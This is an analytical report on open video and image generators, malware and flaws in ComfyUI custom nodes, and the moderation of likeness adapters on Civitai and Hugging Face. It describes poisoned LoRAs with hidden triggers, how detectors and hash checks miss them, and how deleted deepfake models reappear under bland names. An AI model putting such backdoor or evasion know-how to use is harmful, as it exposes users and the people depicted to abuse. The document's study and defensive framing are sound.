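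H3 has 33 billion parameters and makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds at 24 frames a second. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Open Weights Land With Native ComfyUI Support* (2026), a single transformer denoises the latents for picture and sound together, so there is no separate motion module to insert. One request can include up to nine reference pictures, three videos and three sound clips. ComfyUI could run the model on the day its weights came out. The main file is 61.7 gigabytes, or 19.5 in its most compressed form, and the text encoder adds at least 14.6. AnimateDiff's 1.7-gigabyte module and Stable Diffusion 1.5 are much smaller together.

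Users still customise the new models with adapters, but they have to train new adapters for them. Lightricks' *LTX 2.5* presents the model as built for local use and fine-tuning. ComfyUI's *Changelog* (2026) lists faster loading of LoRAs for the LTX family and support for IC-LoRAs, which make a model follow guide material much as a ControlNet does. In June, ComfyUI added SCAIL-2, a model for replacing a character in a video.

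H3 is harder to adapt because MiniMax released a distilled version, meaning one trained to imitate another model, usually to generate faster. In *Request for pre-distillation / base H3 weights*, the user muchov complains that further training can partly undo the distillation and change how the model behaves. The request shows that some users expect a base model they can retrain as well as a finished generator.

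### Checking a clip instead of a picture

Stable Diffusion's output filter checks one picture at a time, whereas a 15-second clip from H3, at 24 frames per second, has 360 frames. If a filter wrongly blocked one harmless frame in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would block 1 − 0.999³⁶⁰, or about 30%, of harmless clips of that length. The real share would be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and the errors would cluster in fewer clips. A deployer could instead check one frame per second, or only 15 frames, but something visible for only ten frames would then have a 10 in 24 chance of appearing in a checked frame.

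Even a perfect check of each frame can miss harm that appears only in the sequence. For example, one frame may show an envelope in one person's hand and a later frame may show it in another's, and the two depict a bribe only when viewed together. Detecting this requires a filter that processes the whole clip. When a model also generates speech, the filter has to check what people say as well, because a harmless picture may accompany a fabricated statement.

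AnimateDiff complicates things for developers who want to build safeguards into the weights. The subject of a clip comes mainly from the image model and its LoRAs, so removing sexual videos from the motion module's training data would do little to stop someone from making sexual clips by inserting the module into a sexual image model. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that community models could contain inappropriate content, and suggested a safety checker like Stable Diffusion's. This checker would examine frames one by one, and home users could leave it out.

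H3's systems for preparing complex requests and raising the resolution to 2K run only on MiniMax's servers. The company can apply checks when customers use these systems, but the downloaded model can make 768p video without them. MiniMax restricts the open weights in some regions but offers its hosted service worldwide. It says it can enforce content controls, including protections for minors, on its own servers but not once the weights have been downloaded.

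### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The clearest figures on abusive AI video concern CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that its analysts identified 13 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. They placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos not made with AI. The first fully synthetic videos they documented, in 2024, were easy to recognise because they flickered and moved jerkily, but by 2025 realistic motion was common.

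These counts cover only what analysts found and don't estimate how much exists. The analysts record a video as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, so they may count some realistic AI-generated videos as camera footage. They also cannot see material that people keep offline or exchange through encrypted networks. The 26,385% increase is so large partly because the 2024 count was only 13.

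The counts do not show which tools people used. The rise came as open video models spread, but hosted services improved in the same period. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source models offenders' "tool of choice" because they run locally and without moderation. Its analysts have seen offenders on dark web forums warn each other against cloud services, which could keep records and identify them. This is evidence of what people on those forums prefer, but it does not establish how many of the 3,443 videos came from open-weight models.

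## Node editors and the risk of running strangers' code

AUTOMATIC1111's web UI presents its controls on a page, and its code fixes the order of the steps they control. A user who wanted to generate a picture with one model, enlarge it and redraw the face with another model had to find an extension or move the picture between tabs by hand. ComfyUI, an interface released on 16 January 2023, lets users arrange the steps themselves. Each step is a box called a node, and users draw lines from the outputs of some nodes to the inputs of others.

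### A picture as a graph

A minimal graph for making a picture from text has seven nodes, which nine lines connect:

1. Load Checkpoint reads a model file and outputs the denoiser, the text encoder and the autoencoder.
2. A text node encodes the prompt.
3. A second text node encodes the negative prompt.
4. Empty Latent Image sets the picture's size.
5. KSampler takes the denoiser, both encoded prompts and the empty latent. It adds noise from the seed and runs the rounds of denoising.
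6. VAE Decode turns the finished latent into pixels.
7. Save Image writes the file.

To add a LoRA, the user places a Load LoRA node after Load Checkpoint. The denoiser and text encoder pass through this node, which applies the LoRA's changes at strengths the user sets. The autoencoder still connects directly to VAE Decode because the LoRA does not alter it. To add a second LoRA, the user places another Load LoRA node after the first.

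Adding a ControlNet takes three more nodes. One loads its weights, another loads a picture of a pose skeleton, and the third, Apply ControlNet, attaches both to the encoded prompts before they reach KSampler. The graph now has 11 nodes and 15 lines. If the user has only a photograph of the pose, the graph also needs a pose detector, which often comes from a volunteer's custom node.

When the user starts a run, ComfyUI works backwards from Save Image to find the nodes it depends on, and runs each one as soon as its inputs are ready. It keeps the outputs, so the next run repeats only the nodes whose settings have changed and those that depend on them. If the user changes just the seed, only KSampler, VAE Decode and Save Image run again. Changing the LoRA's strength means rerunning seven of the 11 nodes, but ComfyUI does not have to reload the checkpoint, which is often several gigabytes, from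 disk.

The user can save the graph as a workflow, a text file that lists the nodes, their settings and the connections between them. ComfyUI also writes the workflow into the pictures it saves, so opening someone's picture in the program can restore the whole graph. A workflow includes the names of the models and nodes it uses, but not the model weights or the nodes' code. People who load a stranger's workflow therefore often have to install missing nodes before it will run.

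### From one developer to a company

Comfy Org's *Comfy Raises $17M Funding* traces the program to October 2022, when a developer known as comfyanonymous discovered Stable Diffusion and tried to make better pictures of characters with fennec ears. The developer worked with Stability AI for a time, but by June 2024 had left and formed Comfy Org with the other core developers.

In April 2026 Comfy Org raised a further $30 million at a valuation of $500 million. Its announcement, *ComfyUI raises $30M to scale open-source AI for creative production*, reports 4 million users, more than 60,000 nodes by contributors and more than 150,000 downloads a day. It does not define a user, and downloads can include updates and automatic installations, so the number of people who regularly open the program may be much lower. In July ComfyUI had 122,000 stars on GitHub, fewer than the web UI's 162,000, but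 it was still under active development and had a new version in November 2026.

Many of these people now use the program at work. The advertising agency Silverside AI used it for a vodka brand's 2026 Super Bowl commercial, and Comfy Org reports that employers advertise for "ComfyUI artists". These users' computers may hold clients' files and company passwords as well as pictures.

### What a custom node can do to a computer

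A custom node is usually a Python program. Onitza-Klugman, McNamara and Ward (2024), in *Don't Get Too Comfortable*, explain that ComfyUI's server runs the code in its custom nodes folder when it starts. So a node's code runs even if the user never puts the node in a workflow. Like AUTOMATIC1111's extensions, this code has the same permissions as the person who started the program, so it can generally read that person's documents, install other software and send files over the internet.

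In June 2024, 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub* reported that a custom node called ComfyUI_LLMVISION appeared to have been stealing login details. The node was supposed to connect ComfyUI to language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. vpnMentor, a website that earns commissions on security products, examined the code and found that it installed fake versions of the two companies' software packages. The malware could take screenshots, steal cryptocurrency wallets and search for files by keyword. A supposed group called NullBulge claimed responsibility and said it was defending artists against AI.

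Prosecutors later called the group fake and charged one man from Santa Clarita, California. According to *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, he had posted a program for making AI art on GitHub and other sites in early 2024 that contained a malicious file. 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* identifies the program as the ComfyUI extension. A Disney employee downloaded it to a personal computer that spring, which gave the man access to an account where the employee kept personal and work passwords. He used them to download about 1.1 terabytes of files from Disney's Slack, its internal chat service. When the employee did not respond to his threats, he published the files along with the employee's bank and medical information.

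In May 2026, a judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison, MyNewsLA reported. He admitted to breaking into the computers of at least two other people. NullBulge's website had listed login details for hundreds of ComfyUI users, so the real number of victims is uncertain.

### Flaws in honest nodes

A node can also be dangerous because its author made a mistake. Onitza-Klugman and colleagues at the security company Snyk described serious flaws in four packs of nodes when ComfyUI had over 1,300 extensions. ComfyUI-Manager, which many people use to install other nodes, compared each requested node with an approved list but did not check the extra software packages in the request. The Impact Pack accepted uploads without checking where on the disk they would be saved. Bmad-Nodes and AceNodes ran text from a node's input box as program code.

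The authors of the first two packs fixed them. The ComfyUI-Manager team marked the other two as unsafe.

The last kind of flaw also makes workflows risky. A workflow is text that includes whatever its author typed into the input boxes. If a computer has one of the flawed nodes, loading and running a stranger's workflow could therefore run the stranger's code, even if every node on that computer came from an honest author. Onitza-Klugman and colleagues add that users rarely check workflows before importing them.

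Snyk's researchers also tested ComfyDeploy, a company that runs ComfyUI for customers on rented servers. They used the flaw in AceNodes to get into one of the company's containers, which are meant to keep customers' programs apart, and found passwords for an Amazon cloud account there. ComfyDeploy cancelled the passwords and changed its containers. The researchers chose their cases to show what can go wrong, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how common such flaws are. Snyk also sells tools for finding these flaws.

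The danger is greater when ComfyUI is open to the internet, because it has no login of its own and owners who want one have to put another program in front of it. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* found more than a thousand ComfyUI servers online without a login. According to heise's *ComfyUI servers*, attacks that began on 12 March 2026 used a program that searched the address ranges of large cloud companies for these servers. If a server had no node with a usable flaw, the program used ComfyUI-Manager to install a malicious one. The hijacked machines then mined the cryptocurrency Monero, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, and passed on other people's internet traffic. A thousand servers is a tiny share of the claimed 4 million users, but people who run ComfyUI only for themselves at home would not normally show up in such a search.

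ComfyUI-Manager has a security setting meant to block risky installations unless the owner lowers it. Doyensec's *ComfyUI Manager RCE via Custom Node Install* describes a flaw in this protection in versions before 3.31. In versions before 3.38, remote attackers could change the setting, according to OSV's *ComfyUI-Manager has an Unprotected Alternate Channel (CWE-420)*.

In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory, *VA-26-238-01* (2026), on flaws in ComfyUI itself. In November, the Japanese vulnerability database JVN (2026) listed a flaw in the extension ComfyUI-Easy-Use. Versions up to 1.4.1 could let outsiders run code without logging in, according to 日本時事新聞's *画像生成AI「ComfyUI」の拡張機能に欠陥 認証なしで任意のコード実行のおそれ* (2026).

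### The registry and its scanner

Comfy Org runs a central registry where authors publish versions of their nodes and the company can ban them. Its *ComfyUI 2025 Jan Security Update* (2025) announced restrictions on three practices: using eval and exec, the Python functions that run text as code; installing packages while ComfyUI is running, which makes it hard to see in advance what a node will install; and obfuscation, or deliberately making code hard to read.

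The company planned to phase the rules in. For eval and exec, it would start with warnings, block new uses after one month, and block all public nodes that still used them after about three months. One reader objected that this left nodes with known risks available for months, and wanted the ban to come first. But an immediate ban would have broken workflows that relied on those nodes, including nodes whose authors had used eval harmlessly. By May 2026, Comfy Org's *Standards* prohibited all three practices, although the company still spoke of working with authors to rewrite nodes that broke the rules.

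A scanner checks the nodes for suspicious patterns, such as hidden code and unexpected internet requests. Comfy Org keeps the scanner's code secret but said it would post the warnings in a public channel, where volunteers could help check them. Secrecy makes more sense here than it did for Stable Diffusion's output filter, because malware writers could test their code against a public scanner until it passed.

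The scanner later caught malware in the registry itself. According to Comfy Org's *Upscaler-4K Malicious Node Pack Post Mortem*, one user published two infected packs between 17 and 19 October 2025, under names that suggested a tool for enlarging pictures. The scanner flagged them on 21 October, a maintainer confirmed the malware that evening, and the company banned every version. By then people had downloaded the packs 790 times. (The notice once gives the year as 2024, but its timeline has 2025, and the company's list of earlier incidents from January 2025 does not include the case.)

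A ban stops new installations through the registry, but code from the 790 downloads may already have run. One reader commented under the notice that ComfyUI-Manager still offered one of the banned packs, though the reader's computer may have been using an outdated list.

### Adapters that someone has poisoned

An adapter in a format that allows only numbers cannot read a user's passwords, but the files published with it may still contain code. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running diffusion models. The flaws let a malicious model repository, the folder where an author publishes a model, run code on any computer that loaded it.

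Even a LoRA, which is a file of numbers rather than code, can do something its user did not ask for. Chen and colleagues studied this by making poisoned LoRAs. In their scenario, the attacker copies a popular LoRA, often a paid one, and publishes a free version with a hidden function. The attacker has an ordinary gaming computer and does not know which base model people will use or which other adapters they will add. Users judge the file by its sample pictures and download count.

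The hidden function can take two forms. In concept hijacking, an ordinary word in the prompt makes the model add something to the picture, such as a company's logo when the prompt mentions sportswear, or a link to a fraudulent website. In task injection, the LoRA works normally until someone types a secret phrase, which the attacker could sell, and then it produces sexual or bloody pictures.

Chen and colleagues tried two versions of each form, with five LoRAs for each version. Across the 20 combinations, the hidden function worked in 85% to 100% of the pictures that should have triggered it. The range was the same on Civitai's own image generator, where the site's rules limited them to testing the logo and the link. The function still worked at least 94% of the time on three base models they had not trained it for. After five rounds of merging with harmless adapters in equal shares, it worked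 every time. Someone who mixes a poisoned LoRA into a new one and uploads the result could therefore unknowingly pass on the hidden function.

Some of the detailed results are less alarming. With its strength slider set to half, one poisoned LoRA had almost no hidden effect in three of the four scenarios. When a harmless adapter had one and a half times the weight of the poisoned one, the success rate for the fraudulent link fell to between 22% and 75%, depending on the prompt. The researchers describe accidental activation as close to zero, but on Civitai the logo appeared without its trigger word in 23% of pictures with one of the five samplers and 24% with another, which users would probably notice.

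Civitai and the Chinese site LibLib accepted the poisoned files. Both sites compared uploads with existing files to prevent copying, but the researchers found no check of what the weights do. The researchers kept the test files private and soon deleted them, so the experiment could not show whether later scans or user complaints would have exposed them. In a separate pilot, harmless-looking variants of popular LoRAs gained more than 100 downloads in a day. Both sites acknowledged the researchers' warning but gave no details of any plan to respond. These results show that the attack is possible, but they are not evidence that anyone has used it on the public.

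The researchers also tested PEFTGuard, a program that checks an adapter's weights directly for poisoning. They trained it on 200 clean and 200 poisoned LoRAs. When the hidden content was of a kind absent from the training data, the useful versions classified 62% to 78% of files correctly. The best version caught all 50 poisoned files but flagged 22 of the 50 clean ones. If a site received 1,000 uploads and one was poisoned, a detector with that error rate would flag about 440 harmless files, far too many to remove automatically. Chen and colleagues suggest running adapters in a closed test environment and recording which files went into each merge.

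### What scanning and signatures can catch

A scanner works best on code that looks unusual, such as obfuscated code or a call to eval, which it can flag for a person to read. It is less useful when a harmful action looks like an ordinary one. A node that steals pictures and one that backs them up to the owner's cloud account both open files and send them over the internet, so telling them apart requires knowing which address is the right one.

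Signed releases let an installer detect files that someone has altered on the way. The author uses a secret key to compute a signature for each version, and the installer checks it against the author's public key. This does not protect users from a dishonest author. The publisher of the infected upscaler packs, for example, could have signed them too.

A signature also doesn't help much when attackers take over an honest project's release process. Microsoft (2026) described such a case in AsyncAPI, an open-source project that publishes packages in npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. The attack began in July 2026 with a malicious pull request, a proposed change to the project's code, and malware ended up in the project's own releases. A signature added automatically by the release system would probably have been valid. The first download Microsoft observed of one infected package came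 19 minutes after its publication. In the upscaler case, the scan flagged the packs four days after the first upload, and a scan that slow would have been too late for the first AsyncAPI victims.

A sandbox gives a program access only to chosen files and connections, so it can limit the damage from malware without having to recognise it. Comfy Org said in January 2025 that it wanted to experiment with one for ComfyUI's desktop version. A sandbox could have kept the LLMVISION malware away from saved passwords. However, some legitimate nodes need access to other folders or the internet, and users would have to decide when to grant it. A sandbox also wouldn't protect against a poisoned LoRA, because the LoRA's effects appear only in the generated images.

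### Protecting the user and protecting other people

These measures protect the person installing a node, who usually wants them to work. A user who plans to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), however, has a reason to remove an output filter.

The registry's security rules concern what code does to a computer. A node made for producing NCII would meet all three rules if it didn't use eval, installed nothing and had readable code. Comfy Org could still ban it, since its standards also require nodes to be legal and offer something of value to the community. But users can bypass the registry by copying a node into ComfyUI's folder by hand. This gap matters less for malware, because most people don't want to bypass a check that protects them.

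Most misuse would not need a special node. The 11-node graph described above can make a clothing advertisement or an abusive picture of a real person, depending on the prompt, the LoRA and the guiding picture. Banning the nodes would stop both uses, and nobody could distinguish the two by scanning the nodes' code.

One check could sometimes serve both purposes. A test that revealed the secret phrase in a poisoned LoRA would protect people who downloaded the file for its advertised style and stop a seller from using a sharing site to distribute a hidden tool for sexual images.

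A hosted service can go further, because its operator decides which nodes customers may run. ComfyDeploy allowed only some nodes, and Comfy Cloud, Comfy Org's own hosted version, could do the same. For people who run ComfyUI at home, Comfy Org planned a way to disable malicious nodes remotely through ComfyUI-Manager, without updating ComfyUI itself. The company could in principle use this against nodes made for abuse too. However, it promises that people will always be able to run ComfyUI on their own machines and on their own terms, and a user who works offline or removes ComfyUI-Manager would keep the node.

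## Sharing sites and payment companies as moderators

People who do not train their own adapters can download them from sharing sites such as Civitai, Hugging Face and Tensor.Art. Until 2025, the operators of these sites mostly decided for themselves which files to allow. That year, card payment processors pressed Civitai and Tensor.Art to change their rules.

### How the sites distribute adapters

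Civitai opened in November 2022. To publish an adapter there, a user uploads the file, names the base model, and adds a description, tags and sample pictures. Other users post pictures they have generated, and the site records the models and adapters used to make many of them. Visitors can often trace a picture they like to these files, then download them or use Civitai's own image generator, which charges in an on-site currency called Buzz. A thousand Buzz cost one dollar. According to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Civitai had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month by November 2024.

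Tensor.Art, which opened in 2023, also lets users upload image models and run them on the site. Hugging Face is a more general library that hosts models for translation, speech recognition and many other tasks, along with browser demos where visitors can try a model without downloading it. People usually find its image adapters by searching for words in their names and descriptions, so an adapter with a vague name is hard to find.

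### Judging a file by what it might produce

Moderators cannot review an adapter the way they would review a video, because an adapter has no fixed content. The same file can produce thousands of different pictures, depending on the prompt, the base model and the other adapters in use. Gorwa and Veale describe this problem in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*. A model can contain harmful content, in the sense that it can reproduce pictures or facts it was trained on, but it is also a tool that other people use for their own purposes.

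In 2022, a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board, to Hugging Face, which had no rule that covered it. The company's chief executive first suggested that the model could stay if the uploader added warnings and switched off the demo and the one-click installation, but staff later blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool". Hugging Face then wrote a content policy, but it included no principles for judging models until June 2023.

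Gorwa and Veale list three things a site could judge: what the uploader intended, what people have actually done with the model, and what it could do. For example, an adapter might imitate an actor and come with ordinary portraits as samples. If moderators go by intention, they read the title and description, find nothing sexual, and leave it up. This takes the least work, but uploaders can get around it by not saying what a file is for. If moderators go by actual use, they need evidence from other websites or private computers, and they act only after someone has been harmed. If they go by potential use, they would reject the adapter because someone could combine it with a sexual base model. For the same reason, they would reject every other adapter of a real person, including one that a performer made of their own face.

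Before May 2025, Civitai's rules were closest to the first method. They prohibited showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context", and Hawkins and colleagues found that in practice this applied to what visitors could see on the site, such as sample pictures. An uploader could publish an adapter of a celebrity with harmless samples, even if most people downloaded it to make sexual images. The researchers thought such files went against the rule's aim but not its wording.

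Hugging Face's written rules were stricter. In 2023 they banned sexual content made without the consent of the people shown and, more broadly, any content published without the explicit consent of "the people represented". Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 models of real people on the site in December 2024, and none of the model descriptions they examined mentioned consent.

### How many likeness models there were

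Hawkins and colleagues first used Civitai's programming interface to collect every model that an uploader had tagged "Celebrity", and found 34,439. Users had downloaded these models 14,908,183 times since November 2022, an average of about 433 each. LoRAs made up 27,549 (80.0%) of the models. Uploads were still rising, with almost 2,400 new models in December 2024.

A small number of people made many of the models. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. About half of the accounts had uploaded only one. The tag also covered little-known people, including someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

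The researchers then examined a smaller set of models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. They searched for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name, left out those with few downloads, and read the titles and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. They judged that 2,083 were meant to imitate identifiable people, and that 2,008 of these (96%) depicted women. (The separate counts for Stable Diffusion and Flux add up to two fewer in each case, which doesn't change the percentage.) More than nine in ten of the likeness models were on Civitai. Likeness models made up 11% of the Stable Diffusion models and 35% of the Flux models in the Civitai sample.

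These figures measure supply better than harm. One user may download hundreds of files, and download counts don't show what users made. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no pictures. They inferred sexual intent from words in the tags and descriptions, such as "sexy", which 14.5% of the celebrity models had. This method could miss many files, because uploaders had a reason to avoid more explicit words, and it could include some that nobody used for sexual pictures. The second sample left out unpopular models and those without the chosen words in their names, so its percentages don't describe either site as a whole.

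Wagner and Cetinic reached a similar total using a different marker, Civitai's own "person of interest" flag. They found that 15% of adapters, or roughly 33,000 files, imitate particular people. They also collected records of 40.6 million images that users had posted on the site. The share that Civitai rated above its mildest level rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

Wagner and Cetinic appear to include every rating above PG in the 80%. Civitai's next level, PG-13, covers revealing clothing and mild violence, so the figure does not mean that 80% of the pictures were pornographic. The site's ratings also come partly from automatic classifiers, which tend to rate pictures of women as more explicit than comparable pictures of men. The trend is still large. In a sample of about 40,000 pictures, a second classifier counted more than six women for every man.

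### Paying strangers to make an adapter

Civitai also let users commission work through "bounties". A user described what they wanted, uploaded example pictures and offered Buzz for the best entry. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer collected 4,847 of these requests, dated from October 2023 to January 2025, for *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*. Unlike a list of uploads, the requests show what people asked others to make.

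Of the requests, 2,984 were for LoRAs and 1,475 were for images. Sexual or otherwise adult requests made up 48% of the total and had passed half of the weekly total by September 2024. The average reward was $6.00 for an adult request and $5.30 for a worksafe one. All recorded rewards came to about $27,000, though some users also arranged payments that the site did not record.

The researchers confirmed 323 requests for pictures or models of real people, of which 289 concerned women. Civitai displayed a notice on some of these pages stating that only worksafe, non-commercial images of the person were allowed and explaining how that person could ask for the request to be removed. The notice mattered more on explicit requests, but it appeared on only 58.3% of those 24, compared with 85.6% of the 299 worksafe ones.

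The second percentage is 14 of 24 requests, so one request changes it by about four points. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The count of 24 may also be too low. The language model that sorted the requests would not process very explicit pictures, so the researchers gave it only the titles and descriptions of requests that Civitai had rated explicit. For those requests, it could not detect a real person who appeared only in the example pictures. One person then checked the results, to limit how many people saw disturbing material.

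In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for depictions of real people. Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued after the ban and that some were still on the site when they wrote their paper. They also describe four requests that show how hard it is to check consent. In three, users said they wanted pictures of themselves. In the fourth, when other users questioned the request, the poster replied that the woman in the examples was his wife. Civitai's readers could not check this, and if it was false, the woman might never have learned of the request.

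Civitai enforced at least one rule more successfully. It said publicly that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM and was removing about five to ten such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no model in their samples designed for photorealistic pictures of children. They took this as a sign that a site can keep prohibited files out by actively looking for them, although an uploader could have hidden a file's purpose from the researchers as well as the site.

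### Pressure from suppliers

Civitai depended on other companies, and some of them had objected before. In late 2023 the cloud company OctoML ended its business with the site after reports that its systems might have produced CSAM (Engadget, *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*). Payment companies had been less strict. 404 Media had earlier found that Stripe was serving Civitai and another image site, Mage, although Stripe's published rules excluded adult content and services.

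The pressure over payments became public in April 2025, when Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people and several fetishes. It kept content showing real people but made it harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from it, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

This did not stop Civitai from losing its card processor, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported in May. From 23 May, users could no longer use cards to buy Buzz or start memberships.

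On 22 May, the day before the cut-off, Civitai announced in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove all models and pictures of real people. The ban covered private individuals and public figures, sexual and innocent pictures, and fan art of film characters if it showed the actor's face. Civitai said the change was a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies and had to be finished that week. It also cited new laws, in particular the US Take It Down Act, signed a few days earlier.

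The new rule avoided the problem that Gorwa and Veale had described. Moderators now only had to decide whether an adapter depicted a real person, which was usually clear from its title, and no longer had to judge what it was for or what people might do with it. Because the rule was so simple, it also removed harmless files.

Tensor.Art followed in July. It said it was "temporarily" restricting models and posts related to pornography or real celebrities because of pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025). Unlike Civitai's ban, the restrictions also affected sexual pictures of invented characters.

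In October, Civitai relaunched Civitai Green, its worksafe version, as a separate site that accepted card payments (Civitai, 2025). The main site, which it called "freedom-first", kept its adult material but stopped accepting one kind of Buzz for generating it.

In April 2026 Civitai reorganised its sites again. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* reports that civitai.com became the safe-for-work site and adult material moved to a new address, civitai.red, mainly because of payment companies. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* says instead that the whole catalogue and the image generator moved to civitai.red, where users can pay only in cryptocurrency. Neither is a strong source for the details, since Sogni competes with Civitai for customers and TechTactician is a blog that lists alternatives to the site. Civitai's 2026 release notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *Civitai Release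 Notes*, confirm that civitai.red is a working site.

### Whether removal worked

Under the ban, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to a later count by Wagner and Cetinic. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that this would seriously hamper the making of sexual deepfakes, at least for a time. In a Telegram channel devoted to such pictures, users urged each other to save the models, then complained that many were already gone. 404 Media reported that one prolific maker in the group said they had been affected by the removals.

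Others had started saving files earlier in May, when Civitai first mentioned the demands of payment companies. Later in 2025, a reporter searched for copies of the deleted models on Wagner and Cetinic's list. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face. The uploaders had given them names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. A separate website listed what each file really was.

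If Civitai deleted 50,000 models and 5,000 reappeared, about one in ten was available again. The share may have been higher, because hundreds of people were still sharing and uploading files in the archive's chat group, and some copies may have been on other sites. By that count, though, the reporter had not found most of the deleted models on Hugging Face at that point.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, and the reporter found nothing in its rules that explicitly banned models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues had quoted a ban on publishing content without the consent of the people it represents. The rules the reporter quoted covered sexual content made without consent but did not include that broader ban, which Hugging Face had apparently dropped or reworded. Under the narrower rule, a moderator would again have to decide what a file was for, which a name like "Test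 model" does not indicate.

Hugging Face could have found many of the copies by comparing file hashes, without judging the models' purpose. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so an exact copy has the same hash whatever its name. Civitai identifies each file by its hash, and Wagner and Cetinic's list included the hashes of the deleted models. Comparing hashes would not detect files that someone had altered or trained again, which would require screening the weights themselves.

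Two studies of the message board 4chan show what happened to such files afterwards. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed the text of 282,154 posts from June to November 2025 in a long-running discussion about making NCII. The guides shared there linked to 156 LoRAs of 141 women, all of them celebrities, and the researchers found none of men. Mentions of models, adapters and other tools rose briefly in July and August, which the researchers interpret as a possible sign that users had moved their file sharing to the forum after Civitai's ban.

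The timing is weak evidence for that. The data begin in June, after the ban, so there is no earlier period for comparison, and the rise came about two months late. Tensor.Art's restrictions took effect in July and could explain part of the rise. The figure of 156 is also a poor measure of how many adapters survived, because it counts only the files linked in one community's guides. Many of those guides had also gone offline by the time the researchers submitted their paper.

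Individual posts are more informative about what the ban did. In July 2025 one user wrote that people had been making private adapters of celebrities since Civitai's ban, and complained of not being able to find any for two women. This is only one person's experience, but it is consistent with a partly successful ban, since the user could still get some files with more effort but could not find others.

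Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, examined a different 4chan board for 41 days in early 2026. They collected 4,216 working links to models, 1,451 of them to models that their publishers described as sexual. Almost all of the sexual models were on a single archive site, which the researchers left unnamed to avoid advertising it. Of the models shared through that archive, 99.6% had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. Their original sites had deleted 63.0% of them at least once, but the files were still available to download.

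Cui and colleagues conclude that sites should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication, because deleting them later is so unreliable. Their figures support that recommendation better than they support the claim about deletion, because they counted only links that still worked, which excluded any model that had really vanished. The 63.0% therefore shows that many deleted files survived, but not what share of all deleted files did. A check before publication would also have to find a way to judge a file by its possible uses, or apply a simple rule such as Civitai's ban on models of any real person.

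Nobody has measured whether the ban reduced the number of abusive pictures. A good test would compare counts from before and after May 2025, taken from the same places with the same method. It would also account for other changes that year, including new laws and better video models.

### People who need no adapter

Even a complete ban on likeness adapters would protect some people more than others. Hawkins and colleagues report that training one takes at least about 20 photographs, so most of the published files depict people whose pictures are easy to find. Cui and colleagues identified 864 adapters of particular people among the sexual models on the board they studied, and 98.6% depicted female celebrities.

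The finished pictures and videos on the same board had a different mix of subjects. Cui and colleagues used automatic classifiers to identify 24,105 sexual fakes and estimated that 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities. For videos, the share was 60.3%. Many of these were probably made from a single photograph, with a tool that edits a picture or turns it into a short clip. Like IP-Adapter, these tools leave no model file trained on the person for a sharing site to delete.

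The researchers see this as a shift away from celebrities, since earlier studies had found that only a few per cent of such content showed ordinary people. Part of the difference comes from the sites studied. Users of the board posted photographs and asked strangers to alter them, whereas some earlier studies covered a site that accepted only celebrities. The classifier that separated celebrities from others was also only 88% accurate in a test on 100 images. The figures are still good evidence that private individuals make up a large share of the people harmed, and removing likeness adapters would do little for many of them.

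Sites can also affect these cases by restricting general adapters and models made for sexual images. These files work for any subject, including invented ones, so a ban would also remove legal material that many adults want.

### Whether payment companies should decide

Civitai expected its ban to frustrate many creators. Those who object have a reasonable argument, because much of what the rules removed was lawful. Two of the deleted models that reappeared on Hugging Face imitated Vladimir Putin, and people could have used them for satire. The ban also covered fan art and adapters people had made of themselves. Tensor.Art's restrictions affected sexual pictures of people who do not exist. In a democracy, legislatures normally decide what adults may publish, and someone who disagrees can vote or go to court. A Civitai user cannot challenge a payment company in these ways, because the company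 deals only with the site. 404 Media described payment processors as "the ultimate arbiter" of what is easy to find online.

Payment companies have also applied their standards inconsistently. Stripe served Civitai for a time despite its rule against adult content. Later demands came with so little notice that Civitai had to delete tens of thousands of models in a week. A site under such pressure is likely to choose a broad rule it can apply quickly rather than a careful one.

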